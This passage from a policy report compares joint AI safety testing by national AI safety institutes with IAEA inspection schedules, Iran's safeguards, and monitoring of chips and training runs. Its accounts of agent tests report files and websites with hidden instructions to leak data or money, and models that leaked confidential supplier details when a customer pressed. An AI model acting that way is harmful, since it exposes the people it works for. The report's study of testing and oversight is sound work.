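The teams deliberately used different methods on the reading test. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and measured a score of 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and Britain used simpler instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in one country and failed in two. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, concludes that small differences in method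 can have a large effect on results, and suggests that institutes agree on their methods before they start testing.

### Ten languages

The next exercise mainly tested whether a model's safeguards, its training to refuse harmful requests, work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the other members contributed translations, tests or analysis. They presented the results in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025.

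The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The prompts required about 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

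*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Some models gave a warning in Cantonese, Malay or Kiswahili and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI grader was useful for a first pass but missed subtle cases, and some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer twice. Most of the results came from a single run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

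A second strand covered cybersecurity. Britain ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and a French set of 13,000 prompts, all ten times each. Within three months of the pilot, the members had applied one of its lessons by agreeing on their instructions to the model in advance and using the same software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that this made the review faster than in November.

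### AI agents

Nine members, all but the United States, took part in the third exercise, on AI agents. They published it alongside a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The user asked for something harmful in some tasks, while in others the request was innocent but a file or website contained hidden instructions to send out private data or money.

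One model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. In the earlier exercise, chatbots had reached up to 99% in some categories, but the results of the two exercises aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks were different. The agents also lost marks on innocent tasks when they couldn't operate a tool, which happened in about 30% of these tasks in English, so a low score could mean that an agent was either dangerous or incompetent. AI graders disagreed with people in 23 to 28% of cases and were usually too lenient.

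In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Ten attempts per task were hardly more informative than five. Raising the randomness of the answers worsened one model's results, though the summary and the full report differ on which one.

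Some of this advice will soon be out of date. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a token limit high enough for these models could lead testers to underestimate more capable ones. A stronger model might use a higher limit to finish the task, while a weak model that keeps repeating the same steps would gain nothing from it. The advice to find the right limit with a short trial before each full test should stay useful for much longer.

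### Data leaks in ordinary office work

Two members, South Korea and Singapore, followed up one of these findings by testing whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them. They published initial results on 19 January 2026. In one task, an agent had to send meeting notes to everyone who had attended, including people from another company. The notes mentioned that the agent's own company was considering suing that company, and the agent had to keep this from the outsiders.

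The two institutes agreed on the scenarios but built their test environments separately. Each ran 11 scenarios ten times with three models, for a combined total of 660 runs. The best model completed 39% of its runs without any error or leak in Singapore, but only 8% in Korea. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in set-up. The three models ranked in the same order in both countries.

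The institutes then refined the test, extended it to 12 scenarios and used a stronger mix of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., June 2026) reports the new results. Across all scenarios, about 48% of the best model's runs were perfect in Singapore and 33% in Korea. For each of the other two models, the institutes' results differed by about two percentage points or less. The results agreed much more closely than in January, although part of the improvement may come from the new models and tasks.

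They also scored safety separately from competence, which solved a problem from the previous exercise. When a customer in one scenario pressed for confidential details about a supplier, two of the three models completed the task in all of Singapore's runs but leaked confidential details every time.

### How long the tests took

The time between one set of results and the next is a rough upper limit on how long each exercise took, assuming planning for it began after the previous one.

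| Joint test | Members involved | First results | Time since previous step | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 3 | 20 November 2024 | 6 months after the Seoul statement (testing took at most 7 weeks) | about 4 months |
| Languages | 10 | 11 February 2025 | 12 weeks | up to 7½ months |
| AI agents | 9 | 17 July 2025 | 5 months | names withheld |
| Data leaks | 2 | 19 January 2026 | 6 months | names withheld |

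The network published three joint tests in under eight months, while the IAEA's new project on computer security for AI took seven months just to get from approval to the deadline for proposals.

Part of the difference is that the institutes did not issue a call for proposals, select partners or negotiate payments, because their governments already employed the testers. They also chose narrow questions and mostly adapted public tests instead of writing new ones. The first three exercises each had a fixed deadline, because the members wanted something to present in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver.

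The number of participants seems to have mattered less than how they divided the work. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the main tests and most of the others checked answers in languages they knew, so an extra member brought more graders without adding another party that had to approve every step. The test with only two members took the longest, probably because both built realistic email systems, databases and websites for the agents to use. Singapore AISI says that writing good grading criteria for tasks with many steps is slow and difficult. Joint tests will probably take longer as AI models take on longer tasks, unless the institutes can automate more of the preparation and checking.

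The comparison also favors the network, because its exercises produced less than an IAEA project is supposed to. The fusion project has to build lasting databases, while the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test. Even without a treaty, the network's ten members took much longer to write common rules than to run tests. Their first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared 20 months after the launch under the network's new abbreviation, NAAIMES. It covers only the easiest part of the subject, tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which the members had already run together in 2025, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

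### Older models and voluntary access

A short test can still produce old results if the model is already old when testing starts. Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024, seven and a half months before the Paris meeting. Over that period, METR's time horizons grow about twofold if they double every seven months, or fourfold if they double every 3.6 months, the two rates used earlier. The model was about a year old when the full report came out in June 2025. If the institutes had started with a new model and taken the same 12 weeks, the horizons would have grown only 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold by the time they finished. Choosing newer models would therefore have reduced the lag more than working faster.

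The institutes had good reasons to choose open models, which they could download without a company's permission, run on their own computers and describe in detail in public. Open models were also adequate for comparing methods. But a government that wants to know what the most capable model can do needs access to that model, preferably before its release. Some later exercises included closed models, which cannot be downloaded, but the institutes did not name any of the models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how old the closed models were or compare their results with those of newer models.

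Access to unreleased models depends on the companies. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Such access could make joint tests much more useful, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment or grant access too late for testers to do much with it.

Most countries do not belong to the network, and China is the most important absentee. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests admitting Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers, since the United States and its allies might not accept the Chinese government as a member. Admitting them would slow down work on hacking or weapons, where members are already careful about what they share, but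 the risk is much smaller for methods of testing ordinary chatbots.

The network also depends on what each government wants from it. The United States led the pilot and hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. But it took no part in the exercise on agents, the network's largest joint test, even though most of the leading companies are American. It has remained influential in other ways. The 2026 guidance, for example, builds on a NIST draft.

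Responsibility within the American government is also divided. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine agencies and departments with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly in charge of testing models. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. If the most sensitive tests move into that process, other countries may learn less about the results.

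### Could a treaty body run joint tests?

A treaty body could adopt much of this format without new powers. The IAEA can already invite institutions to join a research project and sign unpaid agreements with them. An AI agency could sign one standing agreement with a group of national institutes, then start a new test every few months without another call for proposals. Member states would set general priorities each year, and technical staff would choose the models and publish the results without a vote.

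Such a body could also include more countries without slowing the tests much. Few states have the staff to build a test environment for AI agents, but every state has people who can check answers in its own languages. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and Kiswahili expertise to the 2025 exercise. Singapore has also tried a wider format, a challenge to find data leaks in AI applications that drew participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

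Using the results to enforce rules would be much harder. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in Paris that nobody should take its findings as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. That made publication easier, since no company stood to lose the right to sell its product. If a bad score could keep a model off the market, the developer would challenge the method, and would succeed if one laboratory got a result of 39% and another got 8%. The agency would need agreed procedures, repeat tests in at least two laboratories and a way to settle disputes. Each would add time, although the agency could prepare most of them before a particular model appeared.

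The agency would also need the right to test models before release, which the network does not have. States could grant that right for all later tests in a single treaty. Until then, the agency could invite companies to submit models, which would give it about the same access as the institutes have now.

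## How the IAEA times its inspections and changes its rules

IAEA inspectors already have the kind of standing right to inspect that an AI agency would need. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors can return year after year without a new treaty. The agency decides how often to inspect by estimating how quickly the state could turn each material into a weapon.

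### From material to inspection interval

The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb and makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. If a state has enriched the uranium to at least 20% uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of that isotope. Below 20% it is 75 kg, and the state would still have to enrich the uranium further.

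Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates it pessimistically, assuming that the state has already built every factory it needs, tested the process with a harmless substitute metal, and assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and put the weapon together.

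The agency derives its timeliness goals, the targets for how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing, from conversion time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the usual goals from an earlier edition of the glossary.

| Material | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
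| The same, as powder or another compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a store holds 40 kg of plutonium as oxide powder. That is five significant quantities, so a state could make a weapon with a fifth of the stock. The state would need one to three weeks to convert the powder for use in a weapon. The IAEA's goal is to detect any diversion within one month, so inspectors need to check the store about 12 times a year. They count the containers, measure some of them, and look at seals and camera recordings. If the same plutonium were still inside used reactor fuel, the state would first have to extract it from highly radioactive material. The goal would then be three months, and four checks a year would be enough.

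Inspectors make these visits to catch the sudden removal of a whole significant quantity. They also compare the full stock with the plant's records over a longer period, in case a state takes a little at a time.

The conversion times have hardly changed, and Cochran's figures from 2005 match those in the 2022 glossary. Cochran also reconstructed the timetable for the Hiroshima bomb and concluded that Los Alamos made its last uranium parts in nine days or less. A state starting with metal would therefore need about as long today as the United States did in 1945. A group of technical advisers first put numbers on the goals in 1977. The schedule could last this long only because the danger it was designed for has changed so little, whereas AI capability has not kept a steady pace.

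Enrichment is a partial exception, because the agency adjusted its visits to what a plant could do as well as to the material inside it. Older plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, took months to reach full production after a change of settings. Centrifuge plants take hours. Marvin Miller, a physicist whom Cochran quotes, calculated that a centrifuge plant able to make one weapon's worth of uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium stayed the same, but inspectors visited known centrifuge plants every month, with an element of surprise.

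### Is a month soon enough?

Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pointed out that the one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's own conversion times. A state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. He also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large, because a skilled designer can build a weapon with less. According to Cochran, the agency did not always inspect as often as its goals required, because it had limited resources and member states resisted.

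His broader objection was that all of these periods are too short for a response. Ten days, or even a month, would hardly be enough for IAEA staff to write a report to the Board and for the Board to pass it to the UN Security Council. Diplomats would then need more time to stop the state. If he is right, weekly inspections would raise the alarm sooner but still leave too little time to act.

The agency's case for the goals rests partly on their being approximate guidelines. Its advisers offered the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Under the earlier glossary, detection time had only to "correspond approximately" to conversion time. Few states would have an entire secret production line tested and waiting, so the real margin is usually wider than the table suggests. The IAEA also relies on deterrence.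 A government may hold back if it expects others to detect its work early, even if they might not do so before the weapon is finished.

This is a reasonable defence for most states, but it is weakest for a state that has prepared thoroughly and thinks a finished weapon would protect it from punishment.

Surprise can make up for some of the missing speed. With fixed monthly visits, a state that acts as soon as the inspectors leave has the whole month. Suppose instead that visits come at random, on average every 30 days. The chance that at least one falls within a conversion time of C days is

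P = 1 − e^(−C/30)

If inspectors always notice the loss when they visit, the chance of catching the state in time is about 21% for a conversion time of seven days and 50% for 21 days. The agency gains this chance without making any extra visits. Raising it to 63% for the seven-day case would take an average of one visit a week, at more than four times the cost. The IAEA uses random inspections at short notice, and some of its equipment sends data to Vienna, but both depend on conditions in the state and on what its government permits.

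The IAEA can also lengthen the interval once it has concluded that all the nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, because it no longer has to assume that the state has a hidden factory. This frees inspectors for other countries.

Extra visits would help little at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to separate the plutonium. Operators cannot measure exactly how much plutonium goes in and comes out, and only better measurements would solve this problem. Cochran put the uncertainty at 0.5 to 1% of the amount processed. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 1% plutonium, processes 8,000 kg of plutonium, so the uncertainty is 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. He concluded that a state could remove one significant quantity in about a month without the inspectors detecting it.

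### What changed after Iraq

These calculations apply only to material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared, even though it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. More frequent visits to the declared sites would not have revealed the undeclared ones.

The agency began with the powers it already had. In 1991 the Board received a paper on special inspections, which go beyond routine ones, and on getting the designs of new facilities earlier. Under the old rule, a state normally had to send the design at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a state has to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Since a nuclear plant takes years to build, this gives inspectors years of extra warning.

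In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2 to find ways to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The staff sorted the proposals into Part I, which the agency could carry out under existing agreements, and Part II, which required new authority from states.

One of the most useful Part I measures was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant and laboratories analyse the particles for traces of enriched uranium. Sampling became a standard tool in 1995, and Miller thought it had dramatically improved the agency's chances of catching a declared plant that secretly made weapons-grade material. It took about four years to go from the discovery in Iraq to routine use, even though no state had to sign anything new.

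Part II led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on activities including its uranium mining, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places they don't routinely inspect. It took the IAEA about six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on a text, and only then could individual states begin to accept it.

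Two years later the agency concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state with a protocol remained in peaceful use. Many other states took far longer to join. As of 30 June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the text, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, an average of about five new states a year.

A state can also stop applying the protocol. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006. It applied it again from January 2016, after its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, and stopped in February 2021.

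A smaller reform went through the same process. States with very little nuclear material can have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual checks. The IAEA revised the standard text in the mid-2000s to restore some of them, but each state had to agree to replace its old version. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw no conclusion for 15 of them, the same 15 that still had the original text. Most of these countries have hardly anything to inspect, so the practical danger is small. But the delay is as long as for some much more important changes, which suggests that a government may take decades over a reform simply because it has little reason to hurry.

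### An amendment still waiting after 27 years

None of these reforms changed the Statute. The IAEA has amended it three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and each amendment concerned the article on the Board of Governors. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved two more, which would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members and replace the annual budget with a two-year one. Neither is in force, because two-thirds of all member states must first accept each one under their own constitutional procedures.

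By 12 June 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the amendment to enlarge the Board, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch government's treaty database lists two more acceptances, by Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which bring the total to 70 (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*). The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it.

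The dates of acceptance show a quick start that faded.

| Period | New acceptances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to 2004 | 41 | 41 |
| 2005–2014 | 19 | 60 |
| 2015 to April 2026 | 10 | 70 |

Eight of the last ten acceptances came after the start of 2022. At that pace, the remaining 50 would take about another 30 years. Every three new members of the agency also add two to the number of acceptances needed.

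The amendment is a poor guide to how fast treaties normally take effect. It concerns who sits on the Board, so a state loses little by waiting, and some may prefer the present arrangement. States can move much faster when they want to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became binding in March 1970, only 20 months after states began to sign it. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, far fewer than the two-thirds of all members that the amendment needs. A treaty's conditions for taking effect can therefore matter as much for its speed as the number of states in the world.

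### Layers of speed

These cases can be arranged by who has to agree to a change.

| Change | Who has to agree | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection plan | IAEA staff, under existing rights | Visit to a newly declared Iranian plant | Planned for the next day |
| Board decision | A majority of governors voting | June 2026 resolution on Iran | 6 days after the report |
| New method under existing powers | Staff, with the Board's support | Environmental sampling after Iraq | About 4 years |
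| New agreement | The Board, then each state for itself | Additional Protocol | 6 years to write, 28 more to reach 144 states |
| Amendment of the Statute | The General Conference, then two-thirds of members | Larger Board | 27 years and still not in force |

The agency can quickly make the changes at the top of the table. It writes an inspection plan for each state every year, but staff can change the plan during the year if they learn something new. The Board does not need unanimity to act. The IAEA (2026) resolution of 10 June, for example, passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

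From the fourth row on, the pace depends on national governments and parliaments. But a new agreement has one large advantage over an amendment, because it takes effect separately for each state. The Additional Protocol was already useful in 1999, when only a few states had joined, whereas the amendment has had no effect even though 70 states support it. If the protocol had also needed approval from two-thirds of the agency's members before it applied to anyone, inspectors would have spent years without its powers even in countries that wanted to grant them.

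Some changes that look easy took the IAEA a long time. It first described its method of planning inspections around a whole state, instead of facility by facility, in its report for 2004. It began to tailor the plans more systematically in 2011, and all new plans have followed the current method only since 2014. The method gives inspectors no new rights, but the Director General still had to explain it to the Board in two reports. A quick vote can also come at the end of a slow process. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement 12 days after receiving the Director General's assessment, but the failures it cited went back to 2019.

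The timeliness goals are in the part of the system that can change fastest because the agreements with states don't set them. The standard text for comprehensive agreements calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defines neither term, and technical advisers supplied the numbers later. The agency could therefore change "one month" to "two weeks" without asking 191 states to amend their agreements, though it would need money for the extra visits and some states would probably resist them.

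The definition of nuclear material is harder to change. Under the Statute, the Board can add a substance to the materials that safeguards cover, but a state that already has a comprehensive agreement must accept the addition before it applies there. Neptunium and americium, which could be used in a nuclear explosive, are not in the Statute's definitions. The IAEA instead monitors separated stocks of them through a special scheme with the states concerned. This avoids a formal change, but it also depends on those states' cooperation.

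Some of these delays would be very long by AI's standards. Six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. At their current pace, METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, would double 20 times in that period. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough that the protocol was still relevant when it arrived.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the hardest recent test of the inspection schedule. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

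At the time of the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, stored as a gas compound. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Its conversion time is one to three weeks, and the agency's goal for verifying it is one month. On 30 July 2025, 47 days after the bombing began, the agency reminded Iran of that goal and told it verification was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

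By mid-November 2026 the one-month period had passed 17 times. This does not mean that Iran has built a weapon, because the conversion estimate assumes working factories, and the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The uranium may also be hard to reach. In March 2026 Director General Grossi said the IAEA believed a significant amount of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. But inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is. If they return, they will have to find and measure the stock again and reconstruct what happened to it while they were away.

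The agency kept trying to resume inspections. Its staff met Iranian officials in Tehran and Vienna in August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to do so. The IAEA (2025) told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, 72 days after signing it. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

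One Iranian enrichment plant shows how little a fast inspection schedule can do on its own. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing of Iran began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

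Satellite images have filled a small part of the gap. On 3 March 2026, three days after the new attacks began, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz. In February it had noticed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The images arrive quickly, but they cannot show whether a vehicle is carrying uranium or how much is left in the tunnels.

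Governments disagree about who is to blame for the interruption in inspections. At the Board meeting of 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that there was no technical obstacle and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, also attributes the near-total loss of monitoring to Iran's suspension of access. Iran answers that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again (Naharnet, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The attacks clearly started the interruption, and Iran's refusal has prolonged it. Neither side says that the IAEA was too slow.

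Modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol might have helped the IAEA before the war, but Iran had stopped applying both, and a faster procedure in Vienna for writing new rules would not have changed that. Under the modified code, Iran would have had to tell the agency about the Isfahan plant when it decided to build it. If Iran had kept applying the Additional Protocol after February 2021, inspectors would have had wider access in the years before the attacks. The IAEA has also been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since that month, so even before the bombing it did not know how many centrifuges the country had.

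The nuclear power station at Bushehr allows a comparison within Iran, since the IAEA works there under the same safeguards agreement. The agency inspected the plant in August 2025 and in June 2026. According to a statement to the Board by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, Iran gave the agency no access during the following summer, and it carried out no inspections anywhere in the country. By November inspectors had returned to Bushehr, the only site Iran had let them visit that quarter.

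## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs

The IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium when it lost access, but the enrichment plants had taken years to build, and satellites could photograph them. AI also depends on large, expensive infrastructure that takes time to build. An agency that needs months for each round of work might therefore be able to track chips and data centres, even if it could never track every model that runs on them.

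The closest equivalent in AI to the IAEA's conversion times is how long a given number of chips takes to train a model. That time gets shorter as chips improve and as developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

### Slow buildings and scarce chips

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes roughly one to four years to build. Smaller sites can take much less time. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and said the work took 122 days. An agency that looked for new sites once a year would usually find a gigawatt project during construction, but it could miss a conversion like this one until the chips had been running for months.

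Few companies make advanced chips, so an agency could count the chips near the factory, before they disperse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host any public cloud regions, and nine of those countries have no AI chips in their regions. The cluster figures exclude any secret clusters. An agency with access to both the United States and China could count about nine-tenths of the known computing power, but without American consent it would miss most of it.

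The stock of chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than AI capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every ten months since 2019. At that rate, a yearly inventory would understate the total by a factor of 2.3 by the time the next one appeared, while METR's time horizons would grow by a factor of ten over the same period.

### What inspectors could count

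Belfield would start with declarations, in which companies notify their government before each very large training run and report their biggest data centres. He argued in 2024 that this would be a light burden, because a company carries out such a run only once or twice a year, and the run occupies much of its computing power for months. An agency would need other evidence to catch dishonest companies.

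Satellites can provide some of the information monitors need. Researchers already use images of cooling equipment and substations to estimate how much power a site can draw. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, and one with 10,000 needs about 15. The larger site stands out, but the smaller one looks much like any other commercial data centre. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

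Nuclear arms control has long combined satellite monitoring with on-site inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the United States and Russia agreed under the START I treaty not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Each side also kept inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle and container big enough to hold a weapon covered by the treaty. Chips would be much harder to control this way than missiles, because one ordinary lorry can carry hundreds of chips. The later New START treaty relied on cheaper periodic inspections and data exchanges, but Russia halted the inspections in August 2022.

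An agency could keep better track of chips if each had its own record. Belfield proposes a register with a unique number for every advanced chip, a documented chain of custody and random audits. Export controls currently depend heavily on paperwork, which smugglers can forge. Gomes cites a network that the US Department of Justice broke up, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

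Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a scheme where an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. Gomes favours building such checks into the hardware, so that inspectors can verify what kind of work a chip has done. Chips already in use lack many of these features, so inspectors would have to deal with them in other ways for years.

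| Method | What an agency could learn | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Planned runs, owners, number of chips | Ready, but depends on honesty |
| Satellite images and power data | Location and size of large sites | Researchers already use it |
| Inspection visits | Number and type of chips, records of their use | Feasible with a right of entry |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Proposed |
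| Challenges to chips and built-in checks | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Under development |

An agency could therefore begin counting large sites with existing methods. It would have much more trouble verifying how their owners use them.

### From conversion time to training time

The time a training run takes is

training time = compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

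where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 such chips,

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. Like the IAEA's conversion times, these estimates assume that everything else is ready, with the chips installed, the data clean and the code working.

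To stop a run before it finishes, inspectors have to arrive early enough to leave time for a response. If the agency needs R days to examine the records, report a violation and have the run stopped, the longest safe gap between visits is

inspection interval = training time − R

If R is 14 days, which would be quick, the agency would have to visit the site with 100,000 chips every 15 days and the site with 10,000 chips about every nine months. On the IAEA's scale, the larger site would need visits about twice as often as a store of plutonium, and the smaller one slightly more often than a store of low-enriched uranium.

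Faster chips shorten these intervals. Nvidia's B200 performs a little over twice as many operations per second as its predecessor, the H100, at the same precision.

| Chips at the site | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 145 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 35 hours | 17 hours |

With 100,000 chips that are twice as fast, the run takes as long as the agency's response, so no schedule of visits would work. The agency would need permanent staff on site or equipment that reports continuously. A run at the smaller site still lasts long enough for visits, but there are many more sites of that size, and they are harder to find.

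Developers can also shorten a run by using less precise numbers. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, while older chips usually performed them twice as fast. A rule that counts every operation equally would treat an 8-bit run and a 16-bit run with the same number of operations as the same size. An inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would expect the 8-bit run to take more than four times as long as it does.

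The agency can visit less often if it only wants to establish afterwards what happened. If the operator cannot alter its records, a check every three months might be enough to find an illegal training run. But by then the model would exist, and its owner might have moved it. Unlike the IAEA, the agency would also have to recalculate its inspection intervals with each generation of chips.

### How a fixed threshold ages

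Chips are only half of the calculation, because algorithmic progress also reduces the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / 3ᵗ

A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The next table applies the formula to a run that has to finish in 100 days, on chips that don't get faster.

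| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |

At the start, training the model on 5,000 smuggled chips would take about 580 days, but two years later it would take only 64 days.

Tripling is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The pace may have increased since. OpenAI's own measurements show its models' ability to predict text improving much faster in 2026, and Nesov guesses that methods introduced that year made training about three times as efficient.

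On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were ahead of all earlier models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had assumed that the models took much more compute. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows the main run. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so by this account most of the year's Claude models would fall below its threshold.

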